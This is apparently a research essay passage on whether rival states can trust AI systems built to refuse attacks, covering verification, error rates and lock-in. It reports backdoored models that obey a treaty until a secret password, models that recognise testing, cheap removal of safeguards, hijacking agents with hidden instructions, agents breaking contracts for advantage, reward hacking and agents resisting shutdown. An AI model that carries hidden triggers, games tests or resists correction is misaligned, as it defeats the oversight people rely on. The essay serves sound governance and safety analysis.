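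The comparison also favours the mediator and the contracts by assuming that they work. Every player knew that the mediator would follow its published rule and that the payments would go through. Two rival governments would first have to create a mediator or contract system that both trusted that much. They might manage it for a narrow exchange, such as releasing two deposits at the same moment, because a program can control the deposits completely. A promise not to attack is harder to guarantee, since a government can bypass the program and order someone else to attack.

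In experiments with simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that more information about the other program generally led to more cooperation. They also proved that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect.

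## Whether the other side can check the machine

A machine can reassure a rival only if the rival knows what the machine will do. Duclaux and colleagues' proof about secret changes concerned programs that read each other, but the same problem arises when only State A delegates. If State B can't tell whether A's machine will refuse to attack it or only appears to refuse, B has little more than A's word to rely on.

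### What a small doubt can do

Schelling argued that a commitment is useful only if nobody can reverse it and the other side reliably learns of it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a small chance of error in what the other side observes eliminates the advantage of committing first.

The running example shows why. Suppose B knows that A is aggressive, and A can install either a real machine, which will stop A from exploiting its lead, or a fake. B's inspectors are right 99% of the time. If B were certain A had installed the real machine, it would dismiss a bad report as an error and wait anyway. But A could then install a fake and gain 100, so B would be wrong to be certain. If neither state ever varies its choice, the only stable outcome is that A doesn't bind itself and B attacks.

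van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on that last condition. If the players can choose unpredictably, the game also has an equilibrium in which commitment keeps nearly all its value, provided that errors are rare. In the example, A occasionally installs a fake, and B attacks after most bad reports but not all of them.

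| Chance that a report is wrong | How often A installs a fake | How often B attacks after a bad report | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 72% | 1% | −0.3 |
| 10% | 4% | 82% | 11% | −3.3 |

Both results are far better for A than the 40 it would lose if war were certain. But about 73% of the wars in this equilibrium begin with a false alarm, after A has installed the real machine.

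Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in nearly all such games, at least one of the outcomes that commitment makes possible survives small errors in observing the commitment. But the outcome with no commitment also remains an equilibrium, so theory alone doesn't settle whether players will reach the one that commitment makes possible.

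Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with economics students, who played a similar game five times against changing opponents. In each group, 20 students moved first and could make a choice that paid off only if the second player believed they had made it. When 1% of the signals about the first move were wrong, the number who made this choice rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When 10% were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14, so with experience most first movers learned to commit despite the errors.

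The students generated those errors at random by drawing numbered chips from an urn, but a government that wants to deceive inspectors will look for the faults they are most likely to miss.

Even a perfect inspection may not make A's promise credible if B has to pay for it. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first player's move gives both players the same payoffs as if the move were unobservable. If B were sure that A's machine was real, B wouldn't pay to inspect it, and A would no longer need a real machine. The problem eases if the players are not perfectly rational. States could also avoid it by scheduling inspections in a treaty, so that B doesn't decide each time whether to inspect.

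### Secret instructions

A could publish one set of instructions for its machine and secretly give it another. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz 1991) studies a similar problem, in which agents act for an employer under contracts that rivals can't see. If everyone knows the agent wants the same things as the employer, and that an ordinary contract would give the agent the right incentives, a secret contract can't serve as a commitment. Otherwise, terms the employer adopts only to manage the agent may also make the agent's behaviour towards rivals more predictable.

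An AI agent that does whatever its government tells it resembles the first case, so B should ignore claims about instructions it can't inspect. The second case offers some hope, because A may want its AI agents to refuse unauthorised attacks for fear of a mutiny by its own officers, and B can believe in such a rule without seeing it. But the rule protects A's government from its officers and wouldn't protect B from an attack that A's government ordered.

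*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes other situations in which delegation helps even though rivals can't observe it. The benefit depends partly on whether the players meet repeatedly and on how likely the rival is to learn the agent's terms. Inspections can raise that likelihood.

### How much confidence B needs

B can wait without being certain that the binding is real and will work. Let *w* be its confidence that both are true. If A is equally likely to be aggressive or restrained, the risk of exploitation is (1 − *w*)/2, so B waits, as before, once *w* exceeds about 47%. This threshold is modest because a restrained A would keep its promise without a machine and because B would lose a lot by attacking.

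B needs more confidence when it has more to lose. If B would lose 300 instead of 150 by being exploited, it would tolerate a risk of only 13%, and *w* would have to exceed 73%. If B would lose 1,500, as it might if exploitation ended its independence, *w* would have to exceed 95%.

Inspections can also change what A does. Suppose B will attack if it discovers a fake. An aggressive A gains 100 if its fake escapes detection and loses 40 if it doesn't, so it does better to install a real machine once the chance of detection exceeds 71%. If A's lead were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the chance of detection would have to exceed 96%.

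*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that states have never been perfectly certain about an arms agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. States took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they wanted to solve the verification problem first. They would probably demand at least as much verification for a promise about a technology they expected to determine which states dominate others.

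### Four facts to establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. For a machine that refuses to attack, B would need confidence in four facts:

1. The model follows the promised rule.
2. The copy that A uses is the one B inspected.
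3. Nobody has altered it since.
4. A has no other system, without the rule, that could do the same work.

If B were 90% sure of each fact, and its doubts were independent, *w* would be about 66% and B would wait. At 80%, *w* would be about 41% and B would attack.

But B is unlikely to doubt all four facts equally. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state hiding a violation will try to get past the check it is least likely to fail. If B were 95% sure of the first three facts but only 50% sure of the fourth, *w* would be 43%. Making B completely certain of the first three would raise *w* only to 50%.

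### Testing the rule

B's inspectors could test the model by giving it forbidden orders. A wouldn't want to hand over the model, and B wouldn't want A to see the orders in advance. Confidential computing could keep both secret. Each side encrypts its material and releases it only to a program that both sides have read. Security features in the chip keep the data hidden while the program runs, and the chip signs the result. If the program reports only a pass or a fail, B learns very little else about the model. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology.

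Both sides also have to trust the building that houses the computer. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two states would build, maintain and guard together.

Tests show only how the model behaves when someone tests it. If a model breaks its rule in one situation out of a thousand, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing the fault, and 3,000 have a 5% chance. These figures assume that A hasn't planted the fault. A could train a model to follow the treaty until it receives a secret password, which random tests would almost never include. Recent models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good results may not show how they would behave in a real crisis.

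B could therefore examine how A trained the model as well as how it behaves. A would declare its training data and code, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that the results matched those A had declared. This might expose examples that taught the model to respond to a password. But Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

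### Identifying the model and detecting changes

Inspectors could identify the model by its cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's data. The string doesn't reveal the model, but A can't later present a different model as the one that produced it. If the string for the model in A's data centre matches the string for the model B tested, the two models are the same.

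B still needs to know that the fingerprint came from the model A is really using. Harack and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain it. One uses the security features of the AI chips, which some leading chips already have. The other uses separate devices in the data centre's network, which would record fingerprints of everything passing through it.

The first approach would be quicker to introduce on recent chips, but Baker and colleagues think skilled attackers could probably defeat the existing features. Improving them could take years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and states would have to replace old ones. Inspectors can't examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so B would also have to trust the manufacturer, which would be difficult if it were a company in A.

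Network devices can be much simpler. A and B could make them together in an older type of chip factory, and Harack and colleagues think a determined effort might produce and install them within months. Each state would want to test the devices for hidden functions. If A tested them in private, B might suspect it of tampering, so engineers from both states would have to test them in the same facility.

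To detect later changes, B could rely on seals that show tampering, cameras and random visits. Secure boot could also prevent a chip from starting with unapproved system software. These measures would have to work continuously, because A might need very little time to remove the rule. Lermen and colleagues, for example, removed a model's safeguards with very little computing. But Baker and colleagues mainly consider methods for detecting work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

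A could also leave the inspected model unchanged and alter a copy. Encryption could restrict a model to monitored chips, but A might have kept an unencrypted copy from before the inspections began. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a piece of data.

Fingerprints and signed reports are only as reliable as the cryptography behind them. Researchers have found ways to create different files with the same fingerprint under two older methods, MD5 and SHA-1.

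If A could create two models with the same fingerprint, it could show B one and use the other. If A could forge digital signatures, it could fake a report from an approved chip. A and B could switch to stronger methods once they knew of a flaw, but replacing keys or software inside chips already in use may be slow.

A's promise matters because A is about to lead in AI. That lead may help A find cryptographic flaws before B does, so B can't assume that a method both states considered secure when they signed the treaty will remain secure against A.

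### Looking for another system

The fourth fact is the hardest to establish. A can show that it has a treaty-following system by letting B test one, but to show that it has no other kind, A would have to account for everything else it might be using.

The usual approach is to count chips. A would declare its data centres and what each one does, and B would check that this work uses up the available computing power, for example by comparing the declarations with network records and electricity use. The more of A's computing power B can account for, the less remains for a secret project.

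Even if B can account for A's advanced chips to within 5%, A could easily hide an unrestricted copy of the model. If A has a million chips, that margin leaves up to 50,000 for work that B doesn't know about, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that most of their methods would not reliably detect small-scale use, and that an advanced model might be dangerous even on a small scale.

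B would also have to look for chips that A hasn't declared. Satellites can find large buildings and power supplies, and spies may learn more. Inspectors could interview A's engineers or reward those who report violations. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 1,000 people work on a hidden project and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 50 people, it is 5%. As AI agents take over more of the work, A will need fewer people who could reveal the project.

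Several weak methods can be much stronger together. Suppose each has a 30% chance of finding an undeclared system. If they fail independently, three together have a 66% chance and four have a 76% chance, which is enough to deter an aggressive A in the example. But some methods share a weakness. For example, a small team of loyal engineers might escape both the interviews and the reporting scheme.

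Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could eventually work largely independently: chip security, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. They expect states to be able to circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues similarly thought that rules on computing in data centres could not be verified in 2025, but that five years of serious effort could change this.

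Harack and colleagues were much less hopeful about AI in weapons. Weapons move around, and armed forces want to keep their designs and locations secret. Inspectors could check a weapon when its makers install the AI model, but they would also have to know that nobody replaced the model later. Even after five years of effort, Harack and colleagues expected verification of AI weapons to remain limited. This is a serious weakness if A would use weapons to exploit its lead.

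### The conflict between transparency and security

Information that helps B to trust A may also help B to attack A. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, examines this conflict. Inspectors who visit a military base to count nuclear weapons may also discover weaknesses in its defences. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime.

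Inspections can fail for this reason even if they produce accurate information. Suppose B is 40% confident in A's machine. The risk of exploitation is 30%, which is above B's limit of 27%, so B attacks. An inspection raises B's confidence to 60%, which cuts the risk to 20%. But the inspectors also discover where A keeps its most important chips, which reduces B's cost of attacking from 40 to 25 and lowers its limit to 17%. The risk is still above the limit, so B still attacks, and does so more effectively.

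The conflict is milder if B's intelligence services already know what the inspection would reveal, or if the inspection answers only a narrow question, as confidential tests do. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

Other proposals protect information about where the hardware is and what it does. A could put its military chips in sealed containers, let B inspect them, and then move them to secret locations with monitoring devices still working inside. It could also give B encrypted records and release the key once the information was less sensitive. But A could carry out its military plans during the delay. If A could defeat B in a week, records that B could read only after a month would be useless.

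Built-in rules could ease the conflict, as *Treaty-Following AI* claims, because B would have less reason to watch agents it has already checked. The claim is weaker when B is looking for other systems, because built-in rules don't reduce how much of A's territory and computing power B has to search. B would want to know what is running in A's military and intelligence data centres, including those where A says it has no treaty-following agents.

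Inspecting the agents may also create a vulnerability. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that outsiders can hijack AI agents with hidden instructions, faked interfaces or false certificates. Inspectors who had tested A's agents thoroughly might learn which inputs would make the agents refuse a lawful order to defend A. Keeping the detailed results from B would reduce this danger, but B would then have less evidence for trusting the agents.

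### What rivals can see without a machine

Audience costs, reputation and costly signals are easier for B to check than AI delegation, because B can observe much of what A has done without understanding A's software or trusting a device that reports on it.

| Tool | What B can observe directly | What B still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | What A's leader said | Whether anyone would punish a broken promise |
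| Stationed troops | Roughly how many there are and where | Whether an attack on them would bring in a larger force |
| AI chips deposited abroad | Whether the host has them | Whether A would miss them and the host would act |
| AI system that refuses orders | Data centres and their power supplies | Whether the rule is real and A has no other system |

These observations are sometimes imprecise. In 1949, North Korea had only a very rough estimate of how many American troops remained in the South, but it could tell that most of them had left. By contrast, an AI system can lose its rule without any change that a satellite or a spy outside the building would detect.

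A rival may see a commitment and still not believe it. Khrushchev could hear Kennedy's speech about the missiles in Cuba, but he may not have understood how much backing down would hurt Kennedy at home. When a state delegates to a machine, its rival has to establish that a commitment exists before estimating how strong it is, whereas with a speech or a deposit the rival already knows that it exists.

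Visible tools can therefore reduce how confident B must be in the machine. Suppose A deposits enough chips abroad to deter 30% of the aggressive governments that B can imagine. The risk of exploitation falls from 50% to 35% before B considers the machine. That is still above B's limit, but B now needs to be only about 24% confident that the machine is real and will work, down from 47%.

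## Errors, unforeseen cases and lock-in

Suppose State B has checked State A's machine and is confident that it is real, that it works and that A can't undo it. The first three premises of the case for delegation then hold. The fourth premise is that the promise stays worth keeping in cases nobody foresaw. The more tightly the machine binds A, the more this premise matters, because A is less able to get out of a mistaken promise.

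### Why no promise covers every case

In economics, a "complete contingent contract" specifies what each party must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) why people can rarely write one. People can't foresee every situation, and drafting terms for the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Some events can't be verified, so terms that depend on them are useless. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

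Parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because mentioning it would reveal information they want to keep secret. If A expected to need an exception for a secret operation, asking for one would alert B, so A might sign the treaty without it and hope the case never arose.

AI agents don't yet fill such gaps reliably. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested how well they negotiate and carry out contracts written in ordinary language. The agents left out contingencies that the language allowed them to express, and they broke contracts when doing so was to their advantage.

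Gaps do less harm under the older tools, because a state can still break its promise and accept the penalty. In the running example, A would lose 100 by breaking the promise, through audience costs, reputation and a hostage combined. If in an emergency A would lose 300 by keeping the promise, its leaders could break it and be 200 better off. Ordinary treaties can be even easier to leave. On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration withdrew the United States from more than 60 international agreements and organisations, according to Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026).

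A would bear the whole 300 if it truly couldn't bypass the machine. A's losses in an emergency wouldn't affect what the machine does, just as A's potential gains from attacking don't.

### Four ways a binding machine can fail

A machine can misread events. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted its assessment.

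Some automated systems act too fast for anyone to intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz illustrate this danger with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a state that attacked its rival by mistake might not get the chance to correct the mistake.

A machine can also follow the words of a rule and defeat its purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an OpenAI system that was rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing video game and learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. States exploit wording too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns, and Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that some parties obeyed its wording but violated its spirit.

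Stricter enforcement doesn't solve this problem. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) designed a system in which an AI agent can act only if it supplies a mathematical proof that the action respects a contract. They proved that even a malicious agent can't break the contract's terms, provided certain assumptions about the surrounding system hold. But a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so an agent could supply correct proofs for every booking and still arrange a useless trip.

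Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI to search for such outcomes before anyone signs. A and B could search a draft treaty in the same way. They might find, for example, that a ban on interfering with air defences would let an agent cut off the electricity that the radars need. However, a state that found a useful loophole would have a reason to keep it secret.

A rival could also tamper with the system. If B could forge evidence of an attack by A, it could set off an automatic switch that shut down A's military data centres, then strike while A was weak. Patell and Guest compare this with deceiving an active shield. To keep A's shield locked, B would have to hide a real attack, perhaps just by jamming a signal. Forging a properly authenticated message is probably harder than jamming one, but faking a reading on a radar or earthquake sensor may be easier than hiding an attack from it.

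Nobody has built such a penalty machine, so there are no cases of tampering to examine, but hackers working for governments already break into the kind of infrastructure it would control. Patell and Guest suggest that groups such as Volt Typhoon, which American agencies link to China, may already have given a rival a manual version of the switch.

A correct rule can also become harmful when circumstances change. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles. Three decades later, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and President George W. Bush argued that the treaty was stopping the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. He withdrew from it in 2002, a controversial decision that the treaty allowed. A machine permanently bound to the original text would have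 kept blocking missile defences whatever the government decided.

Better sensors should reduce misreadings, more capable AI should find more loopholes before the states sign, and stronger security should make tampering harder. These improvements don't help with an outdated rule, because the machine is already following the rule as the states wrote it.

### How reliable the machine has to be

If nothing backs A's promise, B attacks and the war costs A 40. Suppose an active shield would prevent that war but might one day fire at B by mistake, starting a far worse war that would cost A 2,000. If *p* is the chance of such a mistake over the shield's lifetime, A gains from the shield only if

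2,000 × *p* < 40,

so *p* has to be below 2%. Over twenty years, that is about 0.1% a year. A machine whose mistakes do less damage can make more of them.

| What the machine might do by mistake | Cost to A | Highest acceptable chance over 20 years | Highest acceptable chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a lawful order | 100 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Shut down A's military data centres for a time | 400 | 10% | 0.5% |
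| Fire at B and start a major war | 2,000 | 2% | 0.1% |

A would find it hard to show that a shield met the strictest of these standards. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1% a year, A would have to observe about 3,000 years of operation without a mistake. Simulations could shorten this time, but they would cover only the kinds of situation their designers had thought of.

The shield must be even more reliable if war was already unlikely. If there were only a 10% chance that B would attack, the shield would save A an average of 4, and its error rate would have to stay below 0.01% a year. Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over AI improbable, so this may be the more realistic case.

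If B installs its own shield, each shield can have only about half the error rate that would be acceptable for one alone, because either could start the war by mistake. One shield's mistake might also set off the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network and do far more damage.

If a hostage would already keep the peace, adding the machine brings no gain to offset its errors. A shield with a 2% lifetime chance of firing by mistake would give A an expected loss of 40. The hostage arrangement can also go wrong, but even a one-in-five chance that the host wrongly kept chips worth 35 would give A an expected loss of only 7.

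### Human error

These limits apply only if people would never make the same mistakes. If A's officers had a 1.5% chance of starting the same war by accident over twenty years, and the shield took that decision away from them, A could accept a 3.5% chance of error from the shield instead of 2%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* acknowledges that people also have dangerous flaws, which AI might partly overcome. Officials sometimes break treaties that their governments mean to keep, which *Treaty-Following AI* attributes to weak administration, the culture of particular organisations and, in the worst cases, a breakdown of the rule of law that ends in atrocities.

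A person can sometimes catch a machine's mistake, as a Soviet officer did during a nuclear false alarm in 1983, but the operators in Iraq did not. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this kind of failure to automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much. A supervised machine may therefore be less safe than it appears, and the supervision may still make A's promise less credible. The operators could not save the British plane in a minute, but a minute might be plenty for a government that wanted to cancel a penalty it deserved.

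People tend to make different mistakes, which is one reason to prefer human error to AI error. If a thousand officers each judge a situation for themselves, some will probably notice that something is wrong, whereas a thousand copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake.

### Rules that outlast their purpose

Lock-in can do more damage than a single error because the harm continues for as long as the rule does. Human institutions usually loosen over time, as the people who run them retire or die and their successors read the rules differently. Finnveden and colleagues discussed in 2022 how advanced AI might instead preserve rules indefinitely.

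Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work. A state would give a highly capable AI system the power to enforce a constitution and would store copies of the system in several places, so that losing one wouldn't matter. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, the state would reload the original to check that their goals hadn't changed. The article compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to decide what the American constitution means.

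B might welcome this permanence because it would protect B if A's government changed. But even the states that sign a treaty may not last. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991 for a term of fifteen years, and the Soviet Union collapsed within months. Diplomats could work out new arrangements with Russia, but a machine that enforced only the original text would have had no instructions for dealing with the collapse.

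States may also become locked into using AI agents without intending to. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that shutting agents down may be costly or impractical if they do high-stakes work, and harder still if they can resist. If a promise is believable because the state can't manage without its treaty-following agents, the state also has to keep those agents when they are faulty.

### The conflict with correcting a faulty AI

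AI safety researchers generally want an AI system to accept correction and shutdown, a property they call corrigibility, because developers make mistakes and need to be able to fix a system that turns out to have the wrong goals. A can't repair a machine that it can't alter. Patell and Guest add that a technique for making AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty forever could equally preserve rules that were badly chosen or malicious.

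*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls corrigibility both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical, because a vastly capable system would have to accept limits it could overcome. It might accept them because its developers had successfully given it that value, or because it had concluded on its own that keeping people's trust was worthwhile. Otherwise its design would have to make escape impossible, and nobody has shown how to do that for such a capable system.

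Under a treaty, the machine should accept repairs but block changes meant to help a government cheat, yet the same engineers may make both kinds of change.

A and B could avoid part of this conflict by restricting access to the AI model's weights instead of making the model resist retraining. Neither state can easily correct a model that resists all retraining. If the model accepts retraining but A needs B's help to reach the weights, the two states can still correct it together. B would then rely on the access restriction rather than on the model to resist A's government.

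### Joint keys

A joint key lets A correct its machine, but only with B's help. B may refuse, or want something in return. If a fault were causing A a loss of 60, B could demand almost that much before agreeing to a repair.

A neutral state could hold the second key instead. Suppose an aggressive A would have a 30% chance of deceiving or coercing this state into releasing the machine. The risk to B would be 15%, well below its limit of about 27%, so B would wait unless A's chance of succeeding rose above 53%. A and B can therefore choose a key holder that would release the machine fairly readily in an emergency.

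Finke describes a different proposal, in which the members of an AI agreement hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any member can halt development by withholding its key. This gives the agreement powerful enforcement, but a member could also withhold its key to hinder a rival that had done nothing wrong.

Patell and Guest are unsure whether anyone should be able to stop an automatic penalty, as the United Nations Security Council could have stopped the return of sanctions on Iran. A dominant state might use this power to escape punishment, but without it a false trigger could be disastrous. If the penalty is for an attack by state A on state B, a possible compromise is to let only B cancel it. B would have little reason to excuse a real attack, although A might force it to. After a false trigger, B could spare A the damage, but it might prefer to let its rival's data centres shut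 down.

### Reversible penalties and better evidence

Joint keys take time to use, so they do little about a mistake that unfolds in seconds. Temporary locks on A's assets would limit the damage but somewhat weaken deterrence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a broader remedy, "rollbacks", which are tools for voiding or undoing an agent's actions.

A state could also program the machine to require more evidence before it acts. If a set of sensors has a 1% chance each year of wrongly reporting an attack, the chance of at least one false report over twenty years is 18%. If the machine acts only when two such sets, independent of each other, agree, the chance of a false trigger over the same period falls to 0.2% at most.

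Adding a second set of sensors makes A's promise only slightly less credible. The chance of detecting a real attack falls from 90% to 81%, so the penalty has to rise from about 39 to 43 to deter an aggressive A as much as a certain loss of 35 would. The second set is worth adding as long as the two sets are independent. Most of the benefit would disappear if a rival could fool both sets or if they shared a fault.

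### Expiry dates and notice periods

An expiry date limits how long a state is bound by a bad rule. Finke recommends a five-year term for a possible agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used to train an AI model. During that term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the signatories couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

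A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents. But Finke warns that AI developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its final months preparing to expand, and that interested groups would know when to lobby against renewal.

An expiring machine protects B only if B may catch up before it expires. The same is true of a deposit that A gets back on a fixed date. If B has a 20% chance of catching up each year, A has a 64% chance of still being ahead after two years. With a two-year term, the risk of exploitation is 32%, and B attacks at once. B waits if the term is three years, which lowers the risk to 26%, or five years, which lowers it to 16%.

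A shorter term also leaves less time for errors. A shield with a 0.1% chance of firing by mistake each year has a 2% chance of doing so over twenty years but only 0.5% over five. A would therefore want the shortest term that B would accept.

Finke would also let a signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of an advanced data centre has taken about that long, so the signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started to build one. Notice from A would help B only while B could still counter A's lead. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop advanced AI, partly because withdrawals cause disputes. For example, many governments still don't recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

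Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties didn't foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A treaty-following agent could apply this test and so be less rigid, but A would then have a strong incentive to persuade its agents that circumstances had changed.

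### Paying to escape

Trade agreements often let a country suspend a promise if it accepts a penalty. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model these escape clauses with two trading countries. Each government faces unpredictable pressure from its own industries to keep out foreign goods. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. A government under severe pressure will abandon the agreement altogether if the penalty is too large. With a moderate penalty, it can suspend its promise for a while and then return with its reputation intact.

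Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments are less afraid of being stuck with a bad deal. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it harmed or face equivalent retaliation. Acting on complaints about unfairly cheap imports usually let a country protect an industry while giving up less.

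A similar clause could let A override its machine for a price. If paying it satisfied voters and preserved A's reputation, the usual penalties of 65 would no longer apply, so the price alone would have to reach 100 to deter an aggressive A. A could then escape an emergency that would otherwise cause it a loss of 300, but it would have to endure any emergency that caused a loss of less than 100.

The two states would also have to set the price before they knew what A's lead was worth. If the lead turned out to be worth 300, an aggressive A would pay the 100 and attack, so the machine would have the same weakness as a hostage that was too small. The clause works better in trade because the countries expect to deal with each other again the next year, whereas B might not survive A's temporary escape.

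A narrower clause could release A's weapons only against a third country that had attacked A, and keep the ban on attacking B. This would cover one of the most likely emergencies at less risk to B. It would still require a machine that could identify which country A was really fighting, and weapons that A couldn't use against B after their release.
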